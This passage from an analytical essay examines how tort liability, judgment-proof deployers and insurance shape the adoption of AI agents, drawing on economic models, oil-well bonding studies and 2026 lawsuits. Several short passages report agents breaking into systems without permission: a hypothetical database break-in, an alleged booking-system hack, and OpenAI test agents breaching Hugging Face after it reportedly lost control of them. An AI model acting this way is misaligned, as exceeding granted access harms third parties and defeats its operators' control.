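A negligence rule narrows the gap in timing because a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The richer firm therefore breaks even once the package costs $35,000, after one year instead of three. During the next two years, the expected harm from its carefully run agent exceeds its profit. Shavell notes that a negligence rule leads people to do too much of a risky activity even when they could afford to pay for the harm. Under such a rule, responsible firms may adopt agents almost as early as careless ones and differ mainly in how they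 supervise them.

### Deployers nobody identifies

A deployer with plenty of money can also escape payment if nobody finds out who ran the agent. Suppose a firm with $1 million takes no care, and victims can identify it in only one accident in ten. Its expected liability is $5,000, the same as that of an equally careless firm with $100,000 that victims can always identify. If the firm with $100,000 can also be identified only one time in ten, its expected liability falls to $500.

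Economists long treated being unidentified and being unable to pay as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two have the same effect only under certain conditions, one of which is that care makes accidents less likely but not smaller. Some of the best precautions for autonomous agents, such as spending limits, backups and restricted permissions, do make accidents smaller.

Suppose restricted permissions would cut the harm from an accident from $1 million to $400,000, and the chance of an accident is 5 per cent either way. The restrictions would then prevent $30,000 of expected harm. A rich deployer whom victims identify one time in ten would expect to save $3,000, so it would pay up to that much for them. A deployer with only $100,000 would pay nothing, because it would lose everything with or without the restrictions if an accident happened.

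Even a firm that could pay for the smaller accident may refuse to restrict its agent. Suppose the restrictions cost $10,000 and the firm has $500,000. With them, an accident would cost the firm $400,000 instead of $500,000, which reduces its expected loss by only $5,000. The restrictions are worth buying only if the firm has at least $600,000. Deployers with too little money to pay for the damage therefore have an especially weak motive to limit what an agent can access, while those who could pay but expect to stay anonymous keep some of that motive.

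Criminals are hard to identify, and many have few assets that a court could reach, but Shavell's model fits them only partly. The model treats harm as an unwanted by-product of something useful, whereas an extortionist makes money by causing harm. An agent that locks more files brings in more ransom, so the extortionist has no reason to make it less harmful, even if care is free. The model applies better to damage that criminals don't want, such as a crash that a data thief's agent causes at a hospital, because a thief whom nobody can sue has no financial reason to prevent it.

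People who have no money can still lose years of their lives to prison. Shavell suggests criminal penalties as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, although they are costly to impose. But a thief already risks prison for the theft, so the crash adds a reason for care only if it brings a longer sentence or makes the police look harder, as a crash at a hospital probably would. Criminals can also spend money on hiding, which protects them without making anyone else safer.

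### When poor deployers take more care

Shavell assumed that spending on care leaves the deployer's assets unchanged, which is reasonable if care consists of attention or effort. But when care costs money, a firm that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost that money anyway, so its victims in effect pay for part of the care. The economist T. Randolph Beard identified this subsidy in 1990, and *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) describes how it can lead a firm to take more care than is efficient.

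The subsidy is unlikely to matter much for agents that rarely cause accidents, because a firm benefits from it only if an accident happens. In the example where efficient care costs $16,100, the probability of an accident is about 1 per cent, and a firm with about $1,016,000 would spend roughly $100 too much on care. A firm with $100,000 would still spend nothing on care.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also found a second kind of excess, which is more relevant to agents. A ship's radar makes a collision less likely, while its lifeboats save people after one. If a collision would bankrupt the owner, the owner gains from avoiding it but not from reducing the number of deaths. The owner may then do without lifeboats and spend more than the efficient amount on radar. This can happen even if the owner could have paid for the harm after buying the right amount of both.

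A firm could make the same choice by testing its agent thoroughly and then giving it access to every customer account. Anyone who judged the firm by its testing would think it unusually careful. Its accidents might be rarer than a responsible competitor's, but each would be much larger. Anyone comparing careful and careless users therefore has to consider what an agent can access as well as how often a person checks its work.

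Fear of losing everything might also make poor deployers take more care than their average losses would justify, but the fear would have to be strong. For the firm with $100,000, the $20,000 package lowers the chance of losing everything by only four percentage points. Since 4% of $500,000 is $20,000, the firm should buy the package only if losing its $100,000 would be at least as bad for it as a $500,000 loss. That could be true of a person whose home is at stake, but it is less likely for an investor who set up a company to run the agent and put just $100,000 into it.

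### What drillers and polluters did

The best evidence that ability to pay affects care comes from Texas, where a 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond or similar guarantee covering environmental damage. Before that, a small producer could abandon a leaking well and declare bankruptcy. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to see what changed.

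Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare bonded firms with firms that did not yet need a bond. In the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, Boomhower also used producers in Louisiana as a comparison group to check whether industry-wide factors had caused the changes.

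About 10 per cent of Texas producers would normally have left the industry that year, and the requirement added 5 to 7 percentage points. Small firms accounted for most of the increase. About 28 per cent of the smallest fifth left, up from 16.5 per cent the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. Output also fell by about 5 per cent among the smallest four fifths of firms when the requirement took effect for them, and larger firms took over most of the lost production.

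Firms that left also cleaned up more. They abandoned about 16 unsealed wells a month before the requirement and about three afterwards. Relative to the number of leases they operated, the number of abandoned wells fell by 65 per cent for all firms and 76 per cent for the smallest four fifths. Violations of rules that protect water fell by about 25 per cent. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69 per cent, or 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison.

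The results for abandoned wells and departures are more convincing than those for violations and blowouts, because abandoned wells and departures changed when the bond requirement took effect. Boomhower measured the falls in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law had passed but no firm yet needed the new bond. Firms may have started improving their records then to get a cheaper bond, but the timing makes other causes harder to rule out. The blowout figures also cover the whole state, so they cannot show which firms became safer.

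According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), part of the improvement came from the small drillers with the worst environmental records leaving altogether. This fits Shavell's prediction that judgment-proof firms both do too much of a risky activity and take too little care. But insurers charge more for a bond than the expected damage, because they also have to assess each driller and cover their own costs. Some of the firms that left might have been willing to pay for the harm they caused, but not the extra charge.

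The requirement did not end the problem. In *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, Cowan (2026) reports that Texas's bill for sealing and cleaning up abandoned wells has reached a record $202 million, and attributes this to more wells, deeper wells and higher costs.

The law changed in the opposite direction for polluters in the United States in 1998, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' toxic waste. Until then, courts in some regions had made a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Elsewhere, a parent generally had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance by using the subsidiary to defraud creditors. The ruling applied a strict test everywhere, so it changed the law for some plants but not others.

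Akey and Appel (2018) found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that, over the next five years, subsidiaries in the regions where the law had changed released nearly 10 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than subsidiaries elsewhere. They also became 12 to 25 per cent less likely, relative to the average, to improve their processes to reduce pollution. Their output did not change significantly, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity.

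Two further results make it more likely that the ruling caused the increase. Plants without a parent company gained no new protection from the ruling and showed no such increase, and the effect was concentrated in subsidiaries in poor financial health. The plants reported their own emissions, although the regulator checked for errors. This evidence comes close to the strongest test of the incentive argument, which is whether behaviour changes after a change in who pays.

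### Firms that arrange to be unable to pay

Shavell treated a deployer's assets as fixed, but firms can reduce what victims are able to collect, for example by borrowing against everything they own. A lender with a claim on particular assets gets paid before accident victims do, so a company with $1 million in equipment and a $900,000 loan secured on it may have only $100,000 left for victims. If the owners have taken the borrowed money out as dividends, they have made the company judgment-proof without becoming poorer.

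*Strategic judgment proofing* (2006) analyses an entrepreneur who finances a dangerous business with secured debt. For a given amount of borrowing, secured debt gives the entrepreneur a stronger motive to take care than unsecured debt or selling shares to outsiders, probably partly because a well-protected lender charges less interest, which leaves the entrepreneur more to lose in an accident. But the entrepreneur then borrows too much. The paper recommends letting secured lenders be paid before accident victims only up to a limit.

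Firms can also get rid of the dangerous asset. In the United States, a company must eventually seal an oil or gas well, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A large company that expects a well to run dry can sell it to a small one that may go bankrupt before sealing it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023 to see whether this happens.

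About 8 per cent of oil and gas wells changed operator in a typical year, according to a summary of NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), and wells that earned little changed hands more often. Five years later, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than idle wells that had not. The gap was about 9 points between wells that large firms had sold to small ones and wells that large firms had kept.

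Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, because a small firm with lower running costs can profit from a well that a large firm would close. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to keep producing. But transferred wells produced about as much overall as the others, so the sales did not bring a general increase in output that could offset the delay in sealing. The sold wells may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. The 5-point gap is therefore better evidence that cleanup is delayed after a sale than that sellers intended the delay.

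A company can hand over a dangerous task as well as a dangerous asset. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that exposes employees to substances that may make them ill many years later. If a large firm leaves such work to a small company, the small company may no longer exist by the time its employees become ill. Ringleb and Wiggins linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to the formation of small companies in risky industries between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 per cent.

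Barney, Edwards and Ringleb later found the same pattern in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*. In industries where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created a risk of lawsuits, firms did less of their production in-house and small firms did more of the production. But the counts of small firms in the two studies don't show why those firms were founded. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states with different liability laws for toxic waste. It suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number did not necessarily grow. It also found that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe overall, after allowing for the possibility that pollution influences which laws states pass, so liability can improve care even when some firms escape it.

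Oil shipping is a strong counterexample. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress raised the liability for spills, and most coastal states set no upper limit. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the largest oil companies' share of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States rose from 28.8 per cent in 1989 to 62.2 per cent in 1990 and 66.7 per cent in 1996. Industry observers had expected large oil companies to leave shipping to small operators with old ships and little money.

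Brooks explains this by the chance that the company has to pay for its contractor's accident. In a numerical example, an oil company that does its own shipping carefully makes an expected profit of 79. If a contractor who can pay for only half the damage does the work carelessly, their combined expected profit is 86, because the victims of a spill bear the rest of the damage. Contracting out is more profitable unless the chance that the company has to pay the rest is above 70 per cent. If the damage from a spill doubles, that limit falls to about 57 per cent, so higher liability makes a careless contractor less attractive. The company's loss can come from a damaged reputation as well as from a court judgment.

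The jump from 28.8 to 62.2 per cent in one year is surprisingly fast for an industry that depends on ships and contracts. Brooks also counted subsidiaries as part of the large companies. After the law changed, many of these companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, and Exxon and Texaco took their names off their fleets, although Exxon denied trying to avoid liability. The companies may have kept control of their ships while trying to protect the rest of their assets. Akey and Appel found that this kind of arrangement increased pollution in a different industry.

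### From oil wells to agents

The Texas and *Bestfoods* results concern lawful businesses, so they support the comparison between careful and careless users of agents more than the one between attackers and defenders. The model isn't specific to oil or chemicals, so a small firm whose agent can delete its clients' data has the same reason to skimp on testing as a small driller has to skimp on maintenance.

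The gap between what deployers own and the harm they can cause could be even larger for agents than for drilling. Drilling takes equipment and land rights, which a court can seize. Deploying an agent may take only a laptop and a subscription, yet an agent with access to other people's accounts can do damage far beyond what its deployer owns. Where an agent works only on the deployer's own files, the deployer bears most of the harm, so the model predicts little difference in care between rich and poor deployers.

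Companies could shift the risks of autonomous agents to others, much as oil companies can by selling a well or hiring a tanker. A bank that doesn't want to risk running an agent on its customers' accounts could hire a small company to do it. If the bank expected to pay for that company's mistakes anyway, through a lawsuit or lost customers, it would have reason to supervise the company or do the work itself, as the oil companies did. The bank's choice would therefore depend largely on whom courts hold responsible for the agent.

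Oil wells are much easier to trace than agents. A well stays in one place, and the state records who operates it. Someone who finds money missing from an account may not know that an agent took it, let alone who deployed the agent. Texas could also refuse to renew the licence of a driller that had no bond, but most people who run an agent don't need a licence. A requirement to hold insurance or minimum assets would therefore be harder to enforce for agents, and anonymity would matter more than it did in drilling.

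Some harms also take longer to appear than others. Ringleb and Wiggins studied illnesses that took years to develop, which gave a small company time to close before anyone sued. An agent that pays the wrong supplier or shuts down a client's website causes harm that people notice within days, while its deployer is probably still in business. Stolen data and hidden software flaws are more like those illnesses, because years can pass before anyone discovers the damage.

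All of these industries were using established technology, so none of the studies shows who adopts a new one first. The nearest evidence is the departure of small drillers from Texas. If some of them had been in business only because they could avoid paying for damage, similar firms should also be willing to adopt a risky new technology before others do. But a firm with few assets may also lack the money, staff or customers to make an agent worthwhile. In the adoption condition, its G and s would both be small, and it could deploy the agent later than a rich competitor, though with less care.

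## Who pays in law when an agent causes harm

A court cannot order an AI agent to pay for damage, because an agent owns nothing and is not a legal person in any country. Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the law treats agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners. The victim must therefore find a person or company to sue and prove that the defendant is responsible. If the victim fails at either step, the deployer pays nothing, even if it could afford to.

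### Four possible defendants

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent for the phone numbers of a university's recent graduates. The agent guesses a password, breaks into the alumni database and corrupts it, and the repair costs $200,000. The university could sue the recruiter who gave the instruction (the user), the recruitment firm that set up the agent (the deployer) or the company that built the model (the developer). If the model was open-weight, the developer also published it, which changes the developer's legal position considerably.

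The recruiter asked only for phone numbers, not for a break-in, so the university would have to show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case that raises the same question. A man wanted a place in a sold-out fitness class, and his agent allegedly hacked the booking system. The university would do better to sue the firm, because the recruiter probably can't pay $200,000 and employers generally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work.

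Courts have shown little sympathy for deployers that blame their software. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent like a human one, because otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing their staff with AI. The deployer's supplier may be liable too. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a discrimination case over Workday's automated screening of job applicants to proceed. According to Li, the court held that both Workday and the employer using the system could be directly liable.

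A deployer can try to avoid paying by putting a disclaimer in its contracts. JPMorgan, for instance, makes clients bear losses from an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a disclaimer protects a deployer much better from its customers than from strangers such as the university, which never agreed to anything.

The recruitment firm could also argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. This is a prediction rather than a report of verdicts, but the firm's argument weakens each time another agent's break-in makes the news.

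The developer is usually the richest defendant. The university might claim that the model was defective or that the developer tested it carelessly, and the developer would reply that the firm gave the agent too much access. American law also generally bars a stranger who has lost only money, without injury or property damage, from recovering it in a negligence or product liability case. Many of the mistakes an agent can make, such as paying the wrong supplier, cause only financial loss. Courts could disagree about whether a corrupted database counts as damaged property.

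A publisher of an open-weight model is even harder to hold responsible. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, and the publisher cannot see what people do with it or switch it off. The publisher's licence usually disclaims liability, the publisher may be in another country, and the university may never learn which model the agent used. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has sections on registering foreign AI providers and on unconscionable limits to liability, but it is only a proposal. The victim of an agent built on an open model would probably have to seek compensation from the deployer, and would get nothing if the deployer had no money or nobody could find it.

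### Strict liability or negligence

Under a negligence rule, the university would have to prove that someone took too little care. That could be difficult, because the evidence is in the defendant's logs, and Li notes that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't behave the same way each time.

Firms have less reason to take care when carelessness is hard to prove. In an earlier example, $20,000 of precautions cut the expected harm from an agent from $50,000 to $10,000. A firm that expects to pay whenever it is careless will buy them. If victims can prove carelessness in only one case in three, the firm's expected liability without precautions is about $16,700, so it saves money by skipping them. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the agent caused the harm. Precautions then reduce the firm's total expected cost from $50,000 to $30,000, so it buys them.

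Strict liability also makes the firm pay for the $10,000 of harm that remains after it has taken care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. Leaving that risk with outsiders also encourages firms to engage in too much risky activity, as Shavell described.

The best argument against strict liability is that many injured people already have health insurance or similar cover, as Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Strict liability would make companies buy a second layer of insurance for the same injuries and pass the cost on in their prices. If it prevented $2 of harm per customer each year but added $5 to the price for cover that customers mostly had already, each customer would be $3 worse off.

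Geistfeld's view may have some influence, because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its work doesn't bind courts, but American courts often follow its accounts of the law, especially where they have few precedents. The article gives Geistfeld's own argument, not the institute's position.

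His argument works best when the victims are injured customers. It is weaker for the university in the example, which doesn't buy the recruitment firm's services and so doesn't pay the higher prices. The university may have its own insurance against computer damage, but many victims of an agent's break-in will not.

Another objection is that strict liability for agents alone could lead firms to keep people on tasks that agents would do with less harm. Suppose clerks cause $80,000 of harm a year despite taking due care, and an agent would cause $50,000. If the firm is strictly liable for the agent but liable for the clerks only when they are careless, it would pay $50,000 for the agent's mistakes and nothing for the clerks'. Unless the agent saves it more than $50,000 in wages, the firm keeps the clerks, and outsiders suffer $30,000 of avoidable harm. Applying strict liability to the task,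 whether a person or an agent performs it, would remove this bias.

Courts can also make negligence easier to prove. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without examining the software. By the same reasoning, a court could infer that something was wrong with an agent that broke into a database to find phone numbers. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. He expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

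Members of Congress have proposed both approaches, but neither proposal is law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers pay if they had not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), the Hawley–Murphy bill would also apply to the operators of agents, with criminal as well as civil liability.

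### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal statute on harm caused by agents, so victims there depend on older laws and on the states. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent broke in without being told to. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in October that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, with nobody legally responsible.

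Since January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording covers all four defendants in the university's case. The section, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, does not create strict liability, because defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they didn't cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

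The first big test is a lawsuit over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on the new section and on California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. That word could be an obstacle, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The new section stops OpenAI from blaming its agents but doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew what they were doing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

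California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This anticipates a defence that California law still allows, that the harm was not foreseeable. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

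OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, the case won't show how courts would divide the blame between a developer and a separate deployer.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public, pleading both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit doesn't concern break-ins by agents, but the state's Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. If courts allowed that more widely, founders would find it harder to protect themselves by putting a risky agent into a company with few assets.

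In the European Union, a revised product liability directive takes effect on 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a company that sells a defective AI tool is liable for the harm even if it was not at fault. Victims still have to show a defect, but a court may presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states had until that date to write the directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

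The directive would do little for the university, because only individuals can claim under it and it covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is responsible for harm to people, not for lost money. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect some publishers of open-weight models but not companies that build those models into products they sell.

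A business that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer, so careless deployers mostly remain under national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new approach. Lawmakers were split in October over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

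### Whether deployers have had to pay

Few payments are on record. Air Canada had to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars, but for a false promise rather than an action by an autonomous agent. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. That ruling could be expensive if it stands, since Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but it also concerns statements rather than actions. The Workday ruling only allowed a case to proceed.

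Hugging Face, the obvious party to seek compensation from OpenAI, had not sued by the end of September, and the nonprofit that did sue isn't asking for damages. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted violations by the number of people OpenAI allegedly misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. These demands could matter more than the fines.

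No deployer in these cases has yet had to pay for what an autonomous agent did. That is weak evidence that deployers are safe from liability, because lawsuits take years, most of these agents are new, and settlements are often secret. Companies may also become more careful because they expect to pay later. But the public cases mainly target large, visible companies, and a small firm that lets an agent act freely on other people's accounts has seen little reason to worry about being sued.

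Suing developers could still affect careless deployers indirectly. A developer that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes can charge those customers more, restrict what its agents do or close risky accounts. It can't control someone running an open-weight model on private hardware in these ways, so stronger liability for developers might lead some careless deployers to switch to open models.

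### When holding back becomes negligent

Liability can also push a firm to adopt a technology. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when the barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers. Crews on other tugs along the route heard the forecast by radio and took shelter. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the two tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

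Judge Learned Hand later expressed the test for negligence as a formula, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. If the precaution is using an agent, the burden has to include the expected harm from the agent's own mistakes.

Suppose a payroll company's clients lose an average of $200,000 a year to break-ins. An agent that blocks suspicious logins would prevent $120,000 of that and costs $30,000 to run. An early version also locks out honest clients, costing them $150,000. Preventing $120,000 of harm would then cost $180,000, so the company is right to wait, and a court might find the company careless if it deployed the agent. A later version costs honest clients only $40,000, which brings the total cost down to $70,000, so the company is now careless if it doesn't deploy. The table shows what the company itself can expect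 to pay each year if courts apply the formula perfectly.

| Version of the agent | Company waits | Company deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $0 | $180,000 |
| Later | $120,000 | $30,000 |

The rule that holds the company back at first later gives it a strong reason to deploy. The change would probably come late, because a client locked out by the agent knows what happened, but a client whose data was stolen has to prove that an agent would have stopped the thief. If clients could prove this in only one case in five, waiting would cost the company $24,000 and would still be the better choice, even though the agent had become worth using.

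Liability should therefore slow defenders while an agent is new, its mistakes are expensive and easy to trace, and few competitors use it. It should speed defenders up once the agent is cheap and reliable and good evidence shows what it prevents. The tug radios met these conditions unusually well, because the tugs that sheltered showed what would have happened with a working radio. Security agents may first meet these conditions in narrow tasks, such as scanning for known flaws. According to Januschewsky, software makers can be liable under the new EU rules for failing to supply security updates while they control a product. That gives them a reason to use agents that find and repair flaws faster.

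But a duty to use an agent doesn't necessarily include a duty to let it act without approval. The radio only provided a forecast, and the captain made the decision, which is Level 0. If an agent that only warns an analyst would prevent most break-ins, a court has no reason to demand one that acts without approval. Liability for failing to adopt agents may therefore lead defenders to use them earlier without giving them much more autonomy.

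The threat of a lawsuit over a missing precaution works only on those who can pay damages. A judgment-proof firm has little to fear from one, and nobody can sue a criminal for failing to keep up with technology. A responsible firm may therefore be quicker than a careless one to deploy agents for protective tasks where they have clearly proved useful.

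## How insurance passes the cost on, and what happens when it is withdrawn

A court may take years to make a deployer pay for an agent's mistake, but an insurer charges its premium before the agent starts work. Insurance can therefore make a firm consider the cost of accidents when it decides whether to deploy an agent and how closely to supervise it. It can also make the firm less careful, because the insurer covers its losses. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much the insurer can see of the agent and how the firm supervises it.

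### Premiums and observable care

In an earlier example, an agent earned its deployer $35,000 a year and had a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 million accident. Spending $20,000 on precautions cut that chance to 1 per cent. Suppose the deployer is strictly liable and insures the whole $1 million, and the premium equals the average payout. An insurer that can check the precautions will charge $10,000 to a firm that takes them and $50,000 to one that doesn't. The careful firm then makes $5,000 and the careless one loses $15,000, the same as they would on average if each paid for its own accidents.

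Now suppose the insurer can't check whether a firm takes the precautions. Once the firm has full cover, it saves $20,000 by skipping them. Economists call this weaker motive to take care moral hazard. An insurer that expects it will charge everyone $50,000, which is more than the agent earns. A firm that would have taken the precautions but can't prove it then has to give up the agent or run it uninsured and risk $1 million.

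An insurer can restore the motive to take precautions by making the firm pay part of any loss. The precautions make an accident 4 percentage points less likely, so they are worth $20,000 to the firm only if it would have to pay at least the first $500,000 of the damage. But a firm that could easily afford to lose $500,000 has less need for insurance.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) describes a second kind of moral hazard, which affects people who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $200,000 who causes $1 million of harm will lose everything whether or not he has a $500,000 policy, so the cover itself doesn't change his incentive to take care. But if he has paid a $30,000 premium, he has only $170,000 left to lose and will take less care.

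Insurers have good reasons to monitor their customers. The research group LawAI notes that reducing risk cuts an insurer's payouts and lets it offer cheaper premiums. Car insurers offer safety training and use telematics, which records how a customer drives. Insurers could use an agent's logs as they use telematics, to check what the agent did and which actions a person approved.

So far, most insurers know little about how their clients use AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that insurers collected little data on it. Some insurers have started to ask, including Beazley, whose underwriters now ask applicants structured questions about AI governance. But Testudo, a specialist in AI cover, promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming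 audits", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That makes the policy easier to sell, but it also makes it harder to charge careless clients more than careful ones.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the nearest guide to what insurers might achieve. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes it as a success: insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their security and charge less to those with good safeguards. Allen cites a much less favorable 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements stayed shallow and unevenly enforced.

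Even well-enforced cyber questionnaires might cover the wrong precautions. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them, no standard cyber precaution would have helped, according to Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. For example, a second login step can prove who started an agent, but not that the agent made the correct payment. The incidents involved all kinds of AI, so the share could differ for agents.

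Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects insurance to reduce harm mainly in catastrophes that hit outsiders, because customers have less reason to punish a firm for these than for a bad product, and managers tend to underestimate them. On this view, insurance could do more to stop an agent from wiping a stranger's database than from sending the firm's own customers wrong invoices.

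### Why judgment-proof deployers stay uninsured

Someone who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause gains little from insurance. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $10,000 has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he buys $1,000 of cover for $100, he would still lose his remaining $9,900 in an accident, so his expected cost rises to $1,090. Full cover would cost $5,000, and four fifths of that would pay for harm that his victims would otherwise bear.

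A firm with $100,000 would make the same choice about the agent in the earlier example. It expects to lose $5,000 a year without precautions or cover, but would pay $30,000 for precautions and full cover. Shavell assumes that people care only about average losses. In practice, a nervous owner might still insure, and a client might demand proof of cover before signing a contract. Otherwise, the firm has no reason to accept an insurer's conditions.

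If insurers require a person to approve every large payment an agent makes, the firms that comply will mostly be those with assets to protect. Their agents become safer and slower, while uninsured firms and criminals are unaffected. Insurance can therefore reduce total harm while widening the speed gap between careful and careless deployers.

### Why agents are hard to price

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and autonomous agents have produced very few. To show how widely AI losses vary, Allen cites Air Canada's payment of about 800 Canadian dollars, a $25 million fraud that used a faked video of executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These cases have little in common except that AI was involved, so the range is better evidence of how loosely people use the term "AI loss" than of how much losses from agents vary. But an insurer pricing agents alone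 has even fewer cases to work with.

Insurers also know less than their customers about the risk. The firms most eager to buy cover may be those with the riskiest agents, a problem known as adverse selection. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and saw hints of this problem among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had serious incidents. Restricted access to the strongest models makes the risk even harder for insurers to judge. According to Allen, the broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't evaluate such models and were having to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

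The most serious difficulty is that one model can fail for many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 careful firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects about 10 a year, and fewer than one year in 500 would have more than 20. Premiums of $10 million and a reserve of $10 million would nearly always cover the claims.

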